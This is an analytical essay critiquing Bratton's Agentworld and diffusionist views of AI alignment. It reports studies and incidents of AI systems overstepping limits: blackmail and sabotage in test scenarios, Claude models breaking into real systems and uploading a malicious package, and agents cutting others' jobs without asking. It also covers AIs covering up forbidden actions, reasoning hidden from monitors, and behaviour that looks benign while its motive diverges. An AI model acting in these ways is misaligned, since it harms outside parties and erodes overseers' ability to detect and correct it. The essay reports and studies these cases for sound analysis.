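Bratton argues against regulating AI. Governments could control nuclear weapons by treaty, he says, because they clearly understood what the weapons would do, but nobody knows what AI will do or even what it is. He concludes that any policy will have unintended consequences.

The history doesn't fit this claim well. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, fifteen years before scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter. The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an even better counterexample. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica, and they built in regular reviews so they could tighten it as they learned more.

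Rules can also deal with the parts of a problem that people understand. A government doesn't need a theory of intelligence to require a company to test a model before release, or to report when an agent breaks into someone's computer. Leaving AI alone has unintended consequences too.

Bratton is right that detailed rules go out of date. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. He is also right that controlling AI companies today is different from controlling AI in the long run. Both points favor rules that governments can revise quickly, but neither shows that policy can't work.

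### Mirrors and ants

Bratton also claims that alignment tries to make AI as humanlike as possible, "an obsequious mirror version of its user". He confuses serving someone's aims with resembling them. A guide dog serves its owner's aims without resembling its owner. A good doctor tells patients things they don't want to hear, and an AI that followed a doctor's professional standards would do the same.

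A better version of the worry is that even an AI that is nothing like us might be limited by our ideas if it had to follow our wishes. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through the imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. He assumes that the ants could solve every technical problem and asks what success would look like by the ants' own concepts.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and kill them there, and the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

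Other memoirs try to avoid both failures. When humans are allowed to study disease but only to give advice, they can't explain a fungus to an ant. When they are allowed to act, but only in ways an ant would recognize, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants on journeys at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be ants as we know them.

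If AI became as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, our values and concepts might be too limited to guide it. This is close to what Bratton says about human self-image, but Conitzer still takes alignment as the goal. He thinks many researchers have less extreme systems in mind, and that their methods may be valuable for those.

The ant example also counts against Bratton's alternative, which is for human culture to adjust to what AI reveals. The ants can't adjust to the theory of infectious disease because they can't understand it. Bratton's own examples, such as other galaxies and the age of the Earth, are discoveries that people could understand once they saw the evidence. His remedy therefore works best when the gap in intelligence is modest, which is also when ordinary alignment is more likely to work. The anteater farm illustrates why people wanted to control AI in the first place.

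Carlsmith tries to take both points seriously. He sees value in encountering something we don't control, and he thinks AI systems may come to deserve moral respect. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one killed and ate him.

### From possible to inevitable

Bratton criticizes the fear of extinction by tracing its history. He says that Nick Bostrom and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began by studying low-probability catastrophes, which later writers presented as inevitable. He suggests that runaway AI was already a popular story and that its inevitability was part of the appeal.

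Bostrom's early work doesn't support the first half of this claim. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster, from all causes, below 25%. The second half is true of some writers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are about as close to certainty as anyone. But their prediction is conditional, and they want governments to keep the condition from being met.

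Other worried researchers are much less certain. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He was still very worried about future ones, and set out a range of possibilities for how hard alignment might be. Researchers may also raise their estimates because they have seen new evidence. Bratton would have to examine their reasons to show that they had slipped into fatalism, but the essay mostly discusses their motives.

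### Does it matter if it is grief?

Calling a belief grief doesn't refute it, just as a patient's terror of a tumor doesn't mean the tumor isn't there. Carlsmith warns against the related mistake of rejecting a claim because believing it could lead to something bad. Bratton correctly says that he offers only a typology, so it can't count as an argument against the beliefs it classifies.

The metaphor still makes one side look futile. Kübler-Ross worked with dying patients, whose bargaining is sad because nobody can negotiate with a terminal illness, but a legislature that bargains with an AI company may get what it wants. Calling regulation "bargaining" assumes that the outcome is already fixed, the same assumption Bratton criticizes in the people he places under acceptance and depression.

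Freud used his list in 1917 to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis, and said that the difficulty was emotional rather than intellectual. Much of psychoanalysis has since fared badly as science, so at least some of the people whose pride it wounded were right to doubt it.

### Good character and good outcomes

By 2026 Bratton was objecting more specifically to developers who try to make a model a good moral actor. In section 2.3 of *Agentworld*, the brief for Antikythera's research unit on societies full of AI agents, he says they presume, "almost unquestioningly", that a virtuous character will lead to virtuous actions and that these will have good consequences. He calls this sequence "far more fragile than it seems". The personality a user meets is only one part of an agent, which also has a model, a memory, tools and permissions, so an agent can sound kind and still do harm.

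That section doesn't name a company, but Anthropic fits the description. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. (This is the same Carlsmith who had worried about fixing the values of future minds.)

Anthropic's researchers have tested whether character affects action. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave models fictional situations in which an agent could get its way through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

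They then trained the model on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

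Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they were trained on beforehand. So training a model's character can change how it acts in new situations, and the phrase "almost unquestioningly" is unfair to the researchers running these experiments.

Some of the results support Bratton, however. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not behavior on separate audits, so a developer could easily have thought the training had fixed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The last two findings suggest that good character can belong to a persona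 that the model doesn't always adopt.

Newer models still have this problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from its writing what it was doing. Lindsey's account deserves extra weight because he works at Anthropic and has no obvious reason to understate the company's success.

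The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older models and found that only some methods carry over to new situations. Lindsey describes how the work has gone more generally. Together they support Bratton's use of the word "fragile", at least for the step from character to action.

Training cannot guarantee that good actions will have good consequences. A well-meaning agent can act on a false report, and under Christiano's definition an aligned AI can still be wrong about the world. Conscientious people also make mistakes, which is why nurses count a surgeon's instruments before anyone closes the wound. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that their methods are not enough without aggressive monitoring during training. Developers can also restrict an agent's tools and permissions, however good its character seems, as Bratton's own list of an agent's parts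 suggests.

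## Agentworld and alignment through wide use

Bratton's doubts about good character lead him from the individual agent to the society it works in. He had been moving in that direction since the summer of 2024, when Antikythera ran a month-long studio at Central Saint Martins, an art and design college in London. In *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024), its announcement of the main lecture, Antikythera asked how societies evolve in relation to AI, as well as how AI bends to society. Fifteen researchers took part in the studio, some from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Antikythera lists ten projects, including a generative AI time capsule and a study of how people and AI systems change by predicting each other.

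In the lecture, which Antikythera published as a transcript, Bratton said that people usually picture AI as a brain in a box. He preferred to study "AI in the wild", meaning systems built into cities, factories and landscapes, where they might interact mostly with one another. He also proposed "bidirectional alignment", in which AI develops to suit human society and society changes to suit AI.

Bratton also warned against "alignment overfitting". In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Bratton fears that people will fix today's values in systems that long outlast them, and he called this an existential risk. The worry is reasonable, because a machine built in 1750 to serve its owners' values might have helped run slave plantations and continued to do so.

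But "two-way alignment" covers two different things. A company that retrains a model to stop deleting users' files has aligned the model, while users who learn to keep backups have adapted to it. Both reduce the damage, but only retraining changes how the model behaves. A society could adapt very well to a system whose behavior did not reflect its wishes.

### An interest in AI spreading

Antikythera has since become a publisher and a kind of scout for investors. Its peer-reviewed journal with MIT Press began in May 2025 with 17 articles, released at an exhibition in Venice, and Antikythera (2025) announced the rest of the first volume that November. Its book series includes *What Is Intelligence?* by Agüera y Arcas, the Google executive, who sits on the journal's editorial board. A March 2026 paper lists Bratton as a member of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team.

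The investment side is a venture called Diffusion, which Antikythera's *Diffusion* describes as a filter for channeling capital, ideas and talent. It promises "insights with real consequences for investment horizons", though not new companies, and looks for projects that speed up the spread of AI "against incumbent interests". The name comes from diffusionism, the view that making general machine intelligence cheap and widely available will do far more good than harm, though the process will be "bumpy as hell".

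The program now has professional reasons to want AI to spread. Some of its closest collaborators build AI, and its advice to investors is worth more if diffusionism is right. However, these interests don't all favor the same kind of AI. In March 2026, Bratton gave a lecture in San Francisco with Prime Intellect, a startup that works on open and decentralized AI, and Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026) calls such AI essential. But Google keeps its most powerful models closed.

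### A trillion of what?

Agentworld is the name of both Antikythera's 2026 research unit and the scenario it studies. In the 60-page brief, Bratton asks readers to imagine 8 billion people living with 800 billion to a trillion human-level artificial minds, or 100 to 125 per person. Most socially important communication would take place between agents. People would send out agents as doubles of themselves, some with the legal power to sign contracts, and would gradually come to resemble their agents as much as the agents resembled them. Most English speakers would be machines, and people would pick up expressions from them.

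Bratton calls the work a "preemptive anthropology", meant to supply concepts for a culture before it has fully formed. He says it isn't prediction, and that the world he describes may never arrive or may already be here. The brief also invites papers for a special issue of the journal, which Antikythera scheduled for fall 2026.

The numbers are best read as illustrations. The 2022 essay used a ratio of 100,000 to one, but in his 2024 lecture Bratton spoke of 80 billion nonhuman speakers, or ten to one. The brief's number is ten times the lecture's, and it includes no calculation for any of the figures.

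It is also hard to know what Bratton is counting, because he regards an agent as a bundle of parts, including a "harness", the software that connects the model to everything else. He adds that an individual agent doesn't exist in the model beforehand but forms during a session, and may be different in the next one.

Suppose an airline uses one model to handle 10,000 conversations at once. Someone could count one agent by counting models, or 10,000 by counting sessions. If each customer's session keeps its own memory, the larger number seems more natural. But if the airline then merges the memories, the population falls to one even though the same work gets done, which doesn't happen with human populations.

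What to count depends on the question. Someone studying the future of English should measure how much text machines produce and how much of it people read. A court needs to know which agents can sign contracts and who answers for them. For safety, the number of different models may matter most, since copies of a model are likely to share its flaws. A trillion agents running on five models could have only five sets of weaknesses. Bratton warns that a population of similar agents can look stable just before they all fail together. He doesn't estimate the number of models, which would be more informative for this risk than the headline figure of a trillion agents.

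There is a similar problem with what Bratton calls the cognitive crossover, the point at which machines do more mental work than people. He compares it to the point, around 1900 in Western Europe and the United States, when machines took over most physical labor, but mental work has no standard unit as physical work does. Bratton points to the volume of text, code and images that AI produces, but this leaves out human thinking that produces none of these, such as the considerable thinking needed to cross a busy street.

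### The argument against a single mind

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, until machines had far surpassed people. Later writers often imagined that this process would end in one enormous mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call that picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

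Their main argument is historical. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand how the whole economy worked, but the system he served could manage it. In the Agentworld brief, Bratton extends the pattern back to complex cells, many-celled bodies and insect colonies, all of which arose when separate organisms joined together. He concludes that the next leap will also come from many minds working together.

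Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside individual models. Two of them helped study DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often reads like a debate, with different voices proposing, questioning and checking. These debates appeared even though developers had rewarded such models only for accuracy. By strengthening the conversation between the voices, the researchers found that it helped explain the models' success on hard problems.

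Bratton also argues that a model can do much more with good tools, a memory and access to what other agents have learned. He therefore thinks capability belongs to the model and these resources together, and that it improves through use as well as training.

Much of this is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the danger that people associate with a single superintelligence, because something made of many parts can still act as one. A wolf acts as one animal, though its body contains trillions of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone. An even better example comes from Evans and colleagues, who point out that a company or a state acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls. A million copies of one model, all working toward the same bad goal, would be a single opponent to everyone else even if they formed a society among themselves.

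The debates inside reasoning models also weaken the case. If one model can conduct a whole debate by itself, the social nature of reasoning is no obstacle to building one very powerful system.

The history also doesn't show that a runaway process is impossible. Bratton calls the single-mind scenario a "category error" because it has no evolutionary precedent, but writing had no precedent either before people invented it. No cell or insect colony could study its own design and improve it within a week. He also argues that growth in intelligence always levels off because energy and coordination limit it. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is, and he expects the combined system to work faster than biology can.

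Recent forecasts raise a problem with timing. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. It puts the chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If such AI arrives, a company could run thousands of copies of it. The resulting intelligence explosion would be as collective as Bratton expects, but it could happen inside that one company before the public had used the results.

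### Alignment through contact

Bratton's view of alignment depends on the public having that time. He argues in the brief that "deep and rapid diffusion" serves two-way alignment better than coordination from above. People try AI in their own work and find uses nobody planned, others copy them, and professions and laws change in response. Medicine, law and teaching would each change at a different speed and fail in different ways. Even children would have simple tools for training their own agents. Alignment would then be "a co-evolutionary outcome of contact" rather than a condition a system must meet before release.

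Part of Bratton's argument is strong. No testing team can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a model, and a hospital needs different rules from a school. Wide use also gives more people a say in how AI should behave than leaving the decision to a few companies. Bratton's approach avoids the need to find one set of values for everybody, which was his main complaint about alignment.

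Bratton's own diagnosis raises a problem for this approach, though. Antikythera describes an "alignment gap" that widens because AI's abilities grow exponentially while society changes at a steady rate. If so, a faster steady rate won't close the gap for long, because exponential growth eventually overtakes it. Bratton suggests that adoption can accelerate itself, but he gives no reason to think it would accelerate enough. Slowing the growth in abilities would also narrow the gap, but he ridiculed the 2023 call for a pause.

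The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree with him that people and organizations, more than technical ability, will determine how fast AI changes the world. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call for deliberate reform of institutions and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's risks. If institutions adapt slowly, it makes more sense to strengthen them before the pressure arrives than to increase the pressure and hope they keep up.

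Learning through contact works best when mistakes are easy to see, do little harm and can be reversed. A teacher who finds that an AI tutor gives away the answers can stop using it. But nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The people harmed may also have had no part in the experiment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a case of this kind, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, but judged that the models had pursued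 their tasks recklessly and explained away signs that their surroundings were real.

Contact with the real world exposed a fault that a sealed test would have missed, as a diffusionist could point out, but the owners of those systems never agreed to help find it. Anthropic was also able to investigate because it was running the tests and controlled the models. If thousands of strangers had been running their own copies, many such break-ins might never have come to light.

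Some faults might not show up in use at all. In a passage on how agents predict one another, Bratton describes behavior that stays "locally predictable while its underlying motive silently diverges" from what observers believe. Alignment researchers worry about this too. A user who sees only good behavior would trust such an agent more over time. To find the problem, someone would have to examine the model's inner workings or test it in situations that ordinary users never create.

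### What groups of agents do

Bratton is more persuasive about institutions. He argues that better individual agents won't be enough to produce a working society. A court depends on the roles of judge, lawyer and juror, whoever fills them, and he thinks large groups of agents need similar roles and procedures. Evans and colleagues call this "institutional alignment". For example, a labor department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and other systems would check the government's AI.

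Two recent sets of experiments bear on the idea. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost within $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed.

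A manager agent divided the job among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by about 59 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't tell how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on one task.

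In the sepsis task, the researchers traced most of the gap to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer stayed within its own part of the job, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss sick patients, and fix it. The same habits appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap.

Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did asking them to review one another's work, even when their instructions emphasized safety. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any other agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the job. For one model on the news task, even that closed only part of the gap.

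These results support Bratton's view that roles matter and that a well-behaved agent is not enough. They give less support to his expectation that conflict will make groups of agents smarter, although the reviewers in the study were colleagues rather than real opponents. They are also evidence against relying on contact to produce alignment, because someone assigned the successful role in advance and the agents didn't reliably invent a substitute by talking to each other.

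*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to Agentworld by giving each agent a different person to serve. In one simulation, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. Agents were also more passive in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often shut down or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

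In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded more often when they couldn't message each other directly (81% of the time, compared with 69.5% when they could), probably because they could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

However, the right structure could make a group better than a single coordinator. In the budget simulation, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable work first, and groups of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. This is good evidence for Bratton's claim that many organized agents can outperform one mind. But the remedies differed between settings, so each needed somebody who understood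 the problem.

A diffusionist could argue that both studies ended too early, because neither gave agents months of shared experience in which customs might develop. But the agents' struggle to share a budget among 16 people is a reason to doubt that a trillion agents would manage well. Until someone shows that such customs do develop, it is safer to assign responsibility before giving agents important work.

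### "P(doom) = low"

Bratton gives a page near the front of the brief to two lines, "P(weird) = high" and "P(doom) = low". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. He gives no number, date or argument for either line.

The rest of the brief offers only indirect support. If no single mind can far outpace everyone else, one familiar route to disaster becomes less likely. Many systems that check one another might also stop any one of them from taking over. But that protection requires that the systems differ and that somebody has built the checks, and Bratton himself warns about populations of similar agents failing together. The tone is more alarmed elsewhere. In the 2024 lecture he treated too much alignment as an existential risk, and Antikythera introduces its investment venture with Buckminster Fuller's words "Utopia or oblivion",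 then warns that the consequences of getting AI wrong are "astronomical, perhaps existential".

In the brief, Bratton compares hostility toward agents to hostility toward immigrants and calls it "artificial xenophobia". Like his stages of grief, this describes a motive for the fear but leaves open whether the fear is justified. The comparison is also poor, because immigrants are people with lives of their own, while agents are mostly products that companies release. It isn't bigotry to ask what a product will do and who is liable for it.

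The chance of doom also depends on what counts as doom. The Trajectory's May 2026 podcast interview with Bratton, *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, is part of a series called "Worthy Successor", about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Bratton argued in the interview that intelligence is a process of the whole planet and not exclusively human or biological.

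At the end of the 2024 lecture, Bratton had explained what this might mean for people. He described the last book by the scientist James Lovelock, who knew he was dying and was content that human beings might give way to another form of intelligence. Bratton said he felt no grief about it either. He also said advanced AI does not imply human extinction, and that people are neither irrelevant nor replaceable. In the Agentworld brief, he rejects the idea of a successor species in favor of a mixture of human and machine intelligence.

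These statements can all be true if people go on living well as one kind of mind among many. They conflict if "giving way" means that people lose control of their future, or die out, while intelligence continues in machines. Many people would call that doom. Bratton's estimate would be more useful if he said whether he counts that outcome as doom.
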